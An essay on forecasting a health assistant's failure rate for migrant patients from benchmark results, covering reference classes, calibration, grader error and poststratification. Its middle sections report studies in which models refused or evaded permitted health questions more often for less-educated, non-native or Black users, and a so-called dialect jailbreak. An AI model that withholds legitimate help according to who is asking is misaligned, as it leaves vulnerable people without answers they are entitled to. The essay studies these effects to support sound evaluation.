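$$P(F \mid A \text{ and } C) = P(F \mid A) \quad \text{for every } C$$

Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class, so that irrelevant details such as the colour of the patient's phone do not shrink the sample. The class of all health conversations is not homogeneous, because splitting it by language gives failure rates of 5% and 15%. Nobody can confirm that the class with the 15% rate is homogeneous either. Suppose half of its 100 conversations came from users over 50, and ten of those failed, compared with five of the rest. The failure rates would be 20% and 10%, but a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such samples even if age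 made no difference.

Kyburg's rules take the size of the sample into account by giving each class a range instead of a single figure. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a computer implementation, which works roughly as follows:

- If one class's range lies inside another's, the two agree, and the tighter range is the better one even if it comes from the broader class.
- If neither range lies inside the other, the two disagree, and the narrower class wins.
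- If two classes disagree and neither contains the other, neither is usable, and the search moves on to a third.

Kyburg did not have benchmarks in mind, but 95% confidence intervals can serve as the ranges.

| Class that contains the patient | Conversations | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmark conversations | 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Second-language writers | 1,100 | 3.2% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
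| Health questions | 2,000 | 5.5% | 4.5% to 6.5% |
| Health questions from second-language writers | 100 | 15% | 8% to 22% |

No interval lies inside another, so the evaluator uses the narrowest class, which gives 8% to 22%. Now suppose the last row held only ten conversations, one of them a failure, and the other rows stayed the same. An interval suited to small samples would run from about 0.3% to 44.5%. The intervals for the three broader classes all lie inside it, so each is consistent with it and tighter. But those three intervals conflict with one another. Of the three classes, the two narrower ones rule out the class of all conversations, and they rule out each other because neither contains the other. This leaves the evaluator with 0.3% to 44.5%.

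### When two classes overlap

Benchmark reports often break results down by one feature at a time. If the clinic had only a breakdown by topic and another by language, it would know that the assistant fails on 5.5% of health questions and in 3.2% of conversations with second-language writers. The patient belongs to both classes, and neither contains the other, so the clinic can't choose between them by taking the narrower one. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. In their invented figures, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. They report that Kyburg's system gives only a range of 0 to 1 for Fred's probability of heart disease, which is no help. They argue that someone with conflicting evidence still needs guidance, and that a sensible answer would combine the two figures.

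A combination is only as good as its assumptions. Loui describes a fallback that pairs a random member of one class with a random member of the other and keeps only the pairs in which both have the outcome or neither does. The share of the remaining pairs that have it is

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

For Fred, the formula gives 1.7%, far below either of his figures, because it treats every rate under 50% as evidence against the outcome. For the patient, it gives 0.2%. A better method compares each class with the overall rate of 2%. Asking about health multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.9, and writing in a second language multiplies them by about 1.6. Applying both factors gives 8.6%, which is closer but still well below the 15% in the benchmark's own data. An evaluator cannot work out how the two features interact from the separate breakdowns. Even knowing that 100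 conversations fall in both classes, the evaluator could conclude only that between 0 and 35 of them failed. The remedy is to ask the benchmark's makers for results on individual conversations, or at least for a table that crosses the two features.

### Whether another idea of probability avoids the problem

All these rules treat a probability as a frequency in some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that other interpretations of probability face the reference class problem too. Someone who derives probabilities from symmetry has to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Someone who regards a probability as a tendency of a physical set-up has to say whether the set-up is "the assistant answers a health question" or something more specific. Someone who regards it as a degree of belief has to say which frequencies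 should guide the belief. A theory that permits any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem only because it gives no guidance on which of them to hold.

Hájek concluded that probabilities are always conditional on some description of the case. On this view, the patient has only conditional failure probabilities, such as 5.5% given that she asks about health and 15% given that she also writes in a second language, and these do not conflict. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects that even a description does not determine a single number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person. Two benchmarks could likewise disagree about second-language writers who ask about health. Höltgen also separates the metaphysical question of whether each event has one true probability from the epistemic question of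 which class to rely on. Hájek's proposal answers the metaphysical question, but the clinic needs to know which class to rely on.

### Reconciling two predictors

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, do not try to find the right class. They start with two people who have made different choices and show how fresh data can bring their predictions together. The two first agree on how large a gap between predictions counts as a disagreement, and on what share of cases with disagreements they can tolerate. The procedure then runs as follows:

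1. Find every case on which the two predictors disagree. Stop if these make up less than the tolerated share.
2. Divide them into the cases where the first predictor is higher and the cases where the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare the observed rate with each predictor's average prediction. At least one predictor must be wrong on average in at least one group.
4. Take the worst mismatch, weighted by the size of the group, and shift that predictor's forecasts for the whole group by the difference. Return to the first step.

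If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases and the shift is $\Delta$, the predictor's average squared error falls by $\mu\Delta^2$. Error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

Suppose one evaluator predicts failure rates from topic alone and another from language alone. They count a difference of more than two percentage points between their predictions as a disagreement, tolerate disagreement on up to 5% of conversations, and test their predictions on a fresh sample with the same make-up and failure rates as the benchmark.

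| Cell | Share | Topic predictor | Language predictor, before | Language predictor, after | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, fluent writers | 70% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Other topics, second-language writers | 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Health, fluent writers | 19% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Health, second-language writers | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 15% |

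At first the two predictors disagree on 30% of conversations. The topic predictor is higher on all the health questions, where the observed failure rate is 5.5% and the language predictor averages 1.9%, so the procedure raises the language predictor's estimates there by 3.6 points. In the second round it lowers that predictor's estimates by 1.2 points for second-language writers on other topics. The two predictors are then within two points of each other on every conversation, and the procedure stops. For the patient with the rash they predict 5.5% and 6.8%, both less than half the observed rate of 15%.

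Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee that the predictors agree, not that they are right. Each correction reduces error, but corrections end once the predictors agree, even if both are wrong about the same people. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Without constants and logarithms, their formula for a sufficient sample is $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share and $\varepsilon$ is the gap. With the example's values, this is 20 million conversations, although a smaller sample may be enough in practice.

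They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two predictors still disagree. They suggest that an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts, or give each person the more favourable prediction, because there are few of them. This assumes, as they state, that the data has the same mix of people as the population. Second-language writers with health questions make up 1% of the benchmark but half of the clinic's service. If the predictors disagreed about exactly these people, the clinic would have to send half of its conversations to the panel.

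### Two opposite verdicts

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that methods of this kind do not solve the reference class problem. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of people with a predicted risk of 80% have the outcome. Writers on fairness often say that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu imagines a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% risk, that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is white, 20 and female. Among people with her score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of those who share all three features. Calibration by race does not show which of these figures is Emily's risk.

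Developers can calibrate a predictor on many more groups, including intersections, but Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated on every group, because anyone can define a group of the cases it gets wrong. She accepts that such methods make predictions more accurate but denies that greater accuracy gives a score the same meaning for everyone. The reconciled example supports her view, because each predictor improved or stayed the same, yet neither came close to the rate for the patient's group.

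Höltgen draws the opposite conclusion and holds that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a way of describing the case and a rule for turning the description into a number. There is no true individual probability for the method to miss. A method is useful if its predictions $p_i$ add up to the number of events that occur, over the sets of cases that the user cares about:

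$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens in case $i$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose the clinic expects 500 health conversations with second-language writers. Predictions of 2%, 5.5% and 15% imply 10, 27.5 and 75 failures. If about 75 conversations fail, only the 15% prediction was calibrated on that set. The clinic can establish this without deciding which figure was the patient's real probability.

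Which sets of events a forecast must get right depends on how good or bad the outcomes are. Höltgen shows that someone can foresee the total benefit or harm of a policy if the predictions are calibrated on each set of events that they value equally. A clinic that fears wrong doses more than clumsy wording therefore needs a forecast that is accurate for dosing errors separately, not just for all errors combined.

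This seems the right way for the clinic to frame the question. Hu asks what a score means for one person, whereas the clinic wants the number of failures in a service, and Höltgen's criterion fits that purpose. The question is still hard because the clinic has to pick a method before it has any results of its own. Höltgen argues mathematically that a method calibrated on a large, unbiased sample will usually be calibrated on the population it was drawn from, but the benchmark is not an unbiased sample of the clinic's patients. The evaluator therefore needs outside evidence about which differences between the benchmark sample and the patients affect the failure rate.

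### From the target population to a list of features

The first step is to write down the target population before looking at any failure rates. "Migrant patients" is too vague. A usable description would be "adult patients of this clinic, and relatives who write for them, asking in English about symptoms, medicines and appointments, through the clinic's phone app with its standing instructions, during the first year." The evaluator can then list the features that might distinguish these conversations from the benchmark's, such as topic, fluency, dialect, schooling, age, and anything the app tells the model about the user.

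Most of the list will have to go, because every added feature divides the 100 closest conversations further. A feature matters to the overall forecast only if the failure rate varies with it and its share differs between the source data and the target population. For a feature that users either have or lack, ignoring it causes an error of roughly

$$(\text{share in target} - \text{share in source}) \times (\text{failure rate with} - \text{failure rate without})$$

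Suppose that 60% of the clinic's patients but only 20% of the benchmark's users left school early, and that the assistant fails five percentage points more often with early leavers. A forecast that ignored schooling would then be two percentage points too low. If the two shares were equal, ignoring schooling would cause no error, however much it affected the failure rate.

The benchmark is a poor place to look for these effects, because a search through many small groups turns up chance differences. Several research teams have tested user features separately, mostly by rewriting the same questions in different styles or attaching different descriptions of the user. These experiments isolate the effect of the wording or description, but they do not capture differences in what people ask, which a forecast has to include. Most of these experiments also use artificial text instead of real users'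 messages. Researchers have begun to check this substitution by comparing real with simulated shoppers.

### Evidence on language, dialect and schooling

*Lost in Translation* (2026) has the data that most closely match the clinic's second-language writers. Its 190,911 requests for help with writing tasks vary in fluency but keep the same meaning, and the researchers collected responses from 34 open models. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of response quality, so the full range of fluency would account for at most about 0.4 points. Word choice and the way writers organised their requests contributed more to this gap than surface mistakes did, so spell-checking patients' messages would probably not close it. Rare, serious failures could still rise sharply when the average loss of quality is this small, because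 the average does not measure them.

Writing in a different language can have much larger effects. In the Hausa study, Oladimeji and colleagues also found that models did not reliably answer in the language of the question. One small model answered a substantial minority of Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language that many of the patients could not have read. The raters flagged none of the frontier model's answers as harmful in either language. A clinic that lets patients write in their first language should therefore treat each language as a feature to match on and test the particular model it will use.

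In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software that applies grammatical rules to rewrite questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks, turning standard American English into six other varieties. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Accuracy generally fell most on questions in Singaporean English. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, that dialect lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points for Gemma, 5.6 for Mistral and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

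The paper's headline loss of up to 20% counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on this measure cannot rise, because it leaves out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. For GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Singaporean English lowered accuracy by 11.2 points on this measure but by only 2.8 points across all questions. An evaluator who wants a failure rate needs the figure for all questions.

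Pan and colleagues also traced much of the loss to three constructions: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a shop on the corner"), leaving out "is" or "are", and "y'all". On the questions where each rule applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full dialect. An evaluator can search conversations for these constructions without guessing which dialect a user speaks. The losses may be larger in practice, because in earlier work the paper cites, models did worse on African American English written by people than on text from the same rewriting software.

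*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* tested the effect of schooling by placing a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude also refused questions about anatomy, female health and drugs, subjects that a clinic cannot avoid. These models date from 2024, and few people introduce themselves with a biography, so the numbers are a poor guide to a current model, but they are a reason to check whether its refusals vary with schooling.

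In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the style of 1,200 invented people, without including their biographies in the questions. They removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer, then tested ten models on the rest. They report that the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups of personas was 20 percentage points on a reading comprehension benchmark, 11 on a common sense benchmark and 28 on a programming benchmark.

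Those gaps look too large. In the paper's own example, the model Qwen-3-32B dropped from 78% to 73% on common sense and from 18% to 12% on programming, which suggests that the larger figures are relative changes. The researchers also picked the best and worst groups after seeing the results, which widens any gap. The pattern across personas is more convincing. Fourteen of them were among the worst quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of the fourteen were described as "less than high school-educated", a description given to only one persona in twelve overall, and another four were "elderly". However, a language model produced the rewrites, so they may not match how such people write. The worst-performing texts had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, both of which an evaluator can measure directly in patients' messages.

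### What the product tells the model about the user

Users can reveal their background by stating it or through the way they write, and the two can affect a model differently. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Qwen and Gemma-3-12B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others gave no profile and phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma-3-12B. A stated Black identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a stated white one, while a stated Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points.

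"Dialect jailbreak", Haq and Saldías's term for the lower refusal rates with dialect, overstates what their counts show. Almost 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and very few cited a policy. Gemma evaded 630 requests with a stated Black profile and 116 in African American English, but only 95 in standard English with no profile. African American English did not reduce evasions compared with standard English without a profile, so most of the drop from 630 seems to come from leaving out the profile. Singaporean English did reduce them, to 16, but the study used a single fixed sentence for each dialect, so even that result may reflect the particular wording.

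If the clinic's app will send the model a patient's age, ethnicity or country of birth along with the message, the benchmark conversations should include similar profiles, because the model could answer a patient's question about a rash without a profile but evade the same patient's question with one. If the app won't send these details, the evaluator can drop stated identity from the list of features to match on and keep those that show in the writing.

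The features to match on also depend on the outcome the clinic wants to forecast. Fluency affected the quality of responses, dialect affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and stated identity affected refusals. A clinic that counts only dangerous advice as failure could leave out a feature that affects only refusals, but it would need to keep that feature if it also counted an unanswered question about chest pain. Graders who see an answer without knowing who asked may miss that it was useless to that patient.

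## Deciding what counts as a failure for these users

The 15% failure rate for health questions from second-language writers depends on what the benchmark's graders counted as a failure. Suppose they failed an answer only if it would endanger an ordinary adult. They would pass advice to take ibuprofen for back pain, even though it would be bad advice for a patient who is seven months pregnant. If the clinic serves many pregnant patients, it needs a different definition of failure as well as an adjustment for its mix of users. Reweighting the old grades cannot change the definition, because the ibuprofen answer still counts as a pass at any weight.

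### The same answer for different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a grade changes when the grader has information about the user. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into general questions about health and personal finance, then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 of them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each by 14 features such as income, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

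OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with only the question and answer and once with a client's profile as well. The models that wrote the answers never received the profile, so both grades were for the same answer.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
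| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, which the scale labels "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, they averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. That is ordinary advice for most people, but the profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking could trigger a relapse. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional,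 but only at the end.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The instructions for grading with a profile allowed o3 to deduct a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the two-point drop may come from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check o3's grades against human experts' grades, and that three profiles per level and theme are not a representative sample of users. The study shows that advice can pass a general test and still be wrong for a particular person, but the clinic cannot learn from it how often this happens.

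Users might close the gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers asked ten professionals per theme which of the 14 features mattered most for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme which they would be most likely to mention. They then added one, three or five features to each question. With the five most relevant features included, the gap between the two grades for highly vulnerable clients fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points for Claude's health answers and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini's. Adding features in the users' order rather than the professionals' made no significant difference, since the top five were nearly the same. The study relied on what people said they would disclose, and it covered only single messages, whereas a real patient might reveal a pregnancy later in the conversation.

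### Evidence from real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same approach to real users. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile of the user from earlier conversations. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grade the answers with and without the profile, and counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

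Adding the profile raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. About a quarter of the conversations that had passed became high-risk, while 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became passes. The increase varied by topic. The high-risk share of fitness and lifestyle conversations rose from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country, while the share for the topics that had already looked riskiest rose by 6 to 16 points. An evaluator therefore cannot correct grades given without user information by adding the same amount to every cell.

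These percentages are not forecasts for the clinic. The participants were paid online workers, and the conversations with enough history to build a profile were riskier than average even before the grader was given the profile. No clinician graded the answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also adapted their scoring method from Kempermann and colleagues, so their method may share some of the same bias.

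### When refusing is the right answer

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces *U-SafeBench*, which tests whether a model acts on a user's profile when it has one. The 157 profiles describe medical conditions and criminal records. In 1,507 cases, the model receives a profile and an instruction that is harmless for most people but risky for that user, such as a pregnant woman's request to buy beer. Another 429 cases pair such instructions with a profile that makes them harmless. The safety score is the share of risky instructions that the model refuses.

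The 18 models averaged 18.6% overall, but only 10.3% where the risk was to physical health. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 63.8%. All 18 date from 2024 or earlier, and three were filters for harmful content rather than general assistants, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

The scoring rule matters more for the clinic than the average score does. If someone with an eating disorder asks how long a person can go without food, U-SafeBench counts any answer as unsafe, even one that explains the danger and suggests where to get help. A clinic might prefer that answer and count a bare refusal as the failure. The rule makes grading easy because the grader only has to recognise a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave the same grade as human graders on 92 of 100 sampled responses, but that isn't evidence that it could judge whether medical advice suits a particular patient.

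### How grading errors change the failure rate

Even with a definition that suits its patients, the clinic has to allow for graders who misapply it. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures it marks as failures, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations it passes.

Let $R$ be the true failure rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. True failures make up a share $R$ of all conversations, and the grader catches a fraction $Se$ of them. Acceptable conversations make up the remaining $1-R$, and the grader wrongly marks a fraction $1-Sp$ of those. The observed failure rate $O$ is the sum of the two:

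$$O = Se \cdot R + (1-Sp)(1-R)$$

Solving for $R$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI graders:

$$R = \frac{O + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the clinic's true failure rate is 9%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The failures it catches add 0.90 × 9% = 8.1% to the observed rate, and the successes it wrongly marks as failures add 0.02 × 91% = 1.8%, for a total of 9.9%. The correction recovers the true 9%. These accuracy figures are realistic for an AI grader on a clear task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when it judged whether two reviewers' comments were similar.

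False alarms distort an estimated failure rate most when failures are rare. A grader with 98% specificity would mark 2% of conversations as failures even if the assistant never failed. If such a grader had produced the benchmark's 2.0% failure rate, that rate would not be evidence that the assistant ever failed. The running example therefore has to assume that its 200 failures were graded more carefully.

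A grader that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader in a commercial service that caught about a fifth of the known types of failure and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch of conversations. If a grader never raises false alarms and marks no conversations as failures, the formula returns zero whatever the grader's sensitivity. The paper concludes that only independent data, such as human grades, can then bound the true rate.

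The correction also adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also graded. If that sample contains 50 true failures and 200 acceptable conversations, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about ±2.2 percentage points around the clinic's 9%, even if the AI grader marks an unlimited number of conversations.

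### A grader's accuracy can change with the users

Now suppose that most of the clinic's conversations come from second-language writers, and that the grader more often mistakes their acceptable exchanges for failures, so its specificity on the clinic's conversations is only 95%. The observed rate becomes 8.1% + 0.05 × 91%, or about 12.7%. An evaluator who corrects this rate with the old specificity of 98% gets 12.1%, which is still about three points above the true rate of 9%.

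*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a drop. It found that six models gave lower ratings for competence and warmth to text by non-native writers, even with no information about who wrote it. But those models were rating the learners' own writing, while the clinic's grader would be judging an assistant's reply. The same bias might affect its rating of the reply, but the study did not test that.

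Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate changes. In principle, an evaluator could therefore measure a grader's accuracy where 2% of conversations fail and use it where 9% do, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Medical researchers have long known that the sensitivity and specificity of a test often change between populations. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a population where the disease is rarer. If graders follow the same pattern, their specificity would be lower in the clinic than on the benchmark, because failures are more common in the clinic.

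Crayton (2026) examined the problem for AI graders in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the grader agreed with a separate AI rater on 92%. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on the kind of prompt.

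With only 48 responses per prompt, those differences could be due to chance. A comparison on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. A follow-up message that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims, compared with a neutral message, by 9.3 percentage points when measured by the automatic grader but by only 2.3 points when measured by the separate rater. The 95% interval for this seven-point discrepancy ran from 1.3 to 12.8 points.

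The choice of test cases also affected the measured accuracy. False alarms made up 13% of the answers that the automatic grader flagged in the balanced sample, and 32% in a sample that Crayton had deliberately filled with difficult cases. Crayton varied prompts rather than populations and used AI raters as the reference, so the study does not show how much accuracy would change for migrant patients. But a new population brings new wording, new topics and a new share of difficult cases, so an evaluator has no good reason to assume that accuracy will stay the same.

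Reusing the old accuracy figures causes the largest errors when the grader is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the resulting error is proportional to $1/(Se + Sp - 1)$. For the clinic's grader, overstating specificity by three points shifts the corrected rate by about three points. If $Se + Sp - 1$ were 0.3, the same mistake would shift it by about nine. In some of Fiedler's simulated comparisons between two models, correcting with reused accuracy figures gave a worse answer than not correcting the grades.

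### Regrading a sample

The clinic can address both the definition and the grading errors by having clinicians regrade conversations from the cells that matter most. The benchmark's 100 health conversations with second-language writers are few enough to regrade in full. In larger cells, the evaluator should draw a random sample that includes conversations the original grader passed. Regrading only conversations marked as failures would reveal false alarms but not the failures the grader missed, and a sample of difficult conversations would not represent the cell.

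The clinicians need to know the users' circumstances, which the benchmark did not record. The clinic can draw profiles from its own patients, in their actual proportions, and match each profile to questions that such a patient could plausibly ask. The clinicians then judge whether each answer would be acceptable for that patient, using a definition written in advance that also covers refusals and answers the patient could not understand. Grading each conversation with and without the profile would show how much the change of users affects the failure rate. If the clinicians confirmed the 15 failures and overturned a quarter of the 85 passes, the proportion in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the cell's failure rate would rise from 15% to about 36%. Because this cell makes up half of the clinic's service, the forecast overall failure rate would rise by more than ten percentage points.

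An AI grader given the same profiles and definition would be cheaper, but it might not use them properly. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI graders altered definitions of safety that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on one set of requests, but only 5% changed on average. The graders followed the new definitions more than twice as well when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2. The large effect of profiles on o3 shows that AI graders can respond to user information, but o3 also had explicit instructions on how to adjust its scores.

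Human graders make mistakes too. Government AI institutes jointly tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders still needed human oversight, but that human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same case again. At least two clinicians should therefore grade each conversation independently and settle their disagreements under a written rule.

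The regraded conversations also provide a rough local check on the AI grader. If 64 of the 100 are acceptable and the grader's true specificity is 95%, the estimate of that specificity will have a margin of error of about ±5 points, too wide to distinguish 95% from 98%. For this cell, the clinic should use the clinicians' grades directly instead of correcting the AI grader's, although the AI grades may still help make the failure-rate estimate more precise.

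## Reweighting benchmark results to the target population

Regrading corrects the failure rates within cells, but the benchmark's mix of conversations still differs from the clinic's. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each cell by its share of the clinic's conversations instead of its share of the benchmark's. The example in this section keeps the benchmark's original grades to show the effect of the mix alone.

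### Poststratification

Survey statisticians use *poststratification* to correct for samples whose make-up differs from the population's. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, for example, they sort the respondents into groups after the interviews, compute a result for each group, and combine the results using group sizes from the census. Valliant (1993), in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, says the technique is used to reduce bias when the sampling list covers the population poorly and to make estimates more precise.

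Benchmark researchers also use reweighting. Truong and colleagues rewrote questions in the styles of invented people, but the rewriting failed more often on hard questions, which left too many easy ones. To correct this, they grouped the questions by the average score of all their models and weighted each group back to its original share.

For the clinic, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the cells, and estimate the share $t_c$ of the clinic's conversations that will fall in each.
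2. Compute the failure rate $\hat r_c$ in each cell from its $n_c$ benchmark conversations.
3. Multiply each rate by the clinic's share and add the results.
4. Compute the standard error from the same shares, rates and counts.

The formula for the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_c t_c^2\,\frac{\hat r_c(1-\hat r_c)}{n_c}}$$

| Cell | Failure rate | Clinic's share | Contribution to forecast | Contribution to variance |
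|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, fluent writers | 1% | 10% | 0.1 points | under 0.1% |
| Other topics, second-language writers | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points | 0.2% |
| Health, fluent writers | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points | 0.3% |
| Health, second-language writers | 15% | 50% | 7.5 points | 99.4% |
| All | | 100% | 9.0% | |

The forecast for the clinic is 9.0%, more than four times the benchmark's 2.0%. Its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 5.5% to 12.5%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 health conversations with second-language writers. Having ten times as many of the other 9,900 conversations would not visibly narrow the interval. If the 100 conversations came from only 20 people, and each person's conversations either all succeeded or all failed, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

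### Conditioning on the cell counts

The standard error is conditional on the benchmark's cell counts. These counts are ancillary because they depend on where the benchmark's makers found their conversations, not on how often the assistant fails.

The survey statisticians D. Holt and T. M. F. Smith made this argument for poststratification in 1979. They held that analysts should base inferences on the group counts in the actual sample, and recommended the poststratified estimate because it "offers protection against extreme sample configurations". Valliant likewise contrasts conditional inference with averaging over every set of counts that random sampling might have produced.

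The choice matters most when the draw is unusual. If the critical cell had contained only 80 conversations, the conditional standard error of the forecast would be 2.0 points, but an evaluator who averaged over all possible draws would still report 1.8.

The clinic has no guarantee that the benchmark's second-language writers are a random selection of those in its target population. In a pollster's random sample, by contrast, the pensioners are a random selection of the population's pensioners, apart from those who refuse to answer.

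### The transport assumption

Poststratification therefore needs the transport assumption. Let $Y$ be 1 if a conversation fails and 0 if it does not, and let $C$ be its cell. For every cell that occurs in the target population,

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = P_{\text{source}}(Y = 1 \mid C = c)$$

It also needs overlap, meaning that every such cell occurs in the source data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the same two conditions for reweighting in general. Machine-learning researchers call a change that satisfies the first condition *covariate shift*. The mix of cases changes, but the relation between a case's features and its outcome stays the same.

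Differences in the questions, in the app's standing instructions or in what counts as a safe answer can all break the assumption. The forecast is then wrong by

$$\sum_c t_c\,\big(r_c^{\text{source}} - r_c^{\text{target}}\big)$$

If the assistant fails in 25% of the clinic's health conversations with second-language writers, and the other cells match, the forecast is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points too low, which exceeds the 3.5-point margin of error. Errors in different cells can also cancel, so the overall forecast can be correct even if the rates for individual cells are wrong.

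### Where the target shares come from

The forecast also depends on the clinic's shares. If they turn out to be 15%, 30%, 25% and 30%, in the order of the table, the forecast is 6.5%, with an interval from 4.4% to 8.6%. Each percentage point that moves from the first cell to the last adds 0.14 percentage points to the forecast.

A clinic that already answers patients' messages can classify a random sample of them. With 200 messages, sampling error in the shares would raise the forecast's standard error only from 1.79 to 1.84 points, so a sample of that size is enough if it comes from the right population. Appointment records are a weaker substitute because they count patients rather than messages, and a few patients with chronic illnesses may send most of the messages. Old messages may also be unrepresentative if patients who never wrote to a nurse start writing to an assistant that replies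 at any hour.

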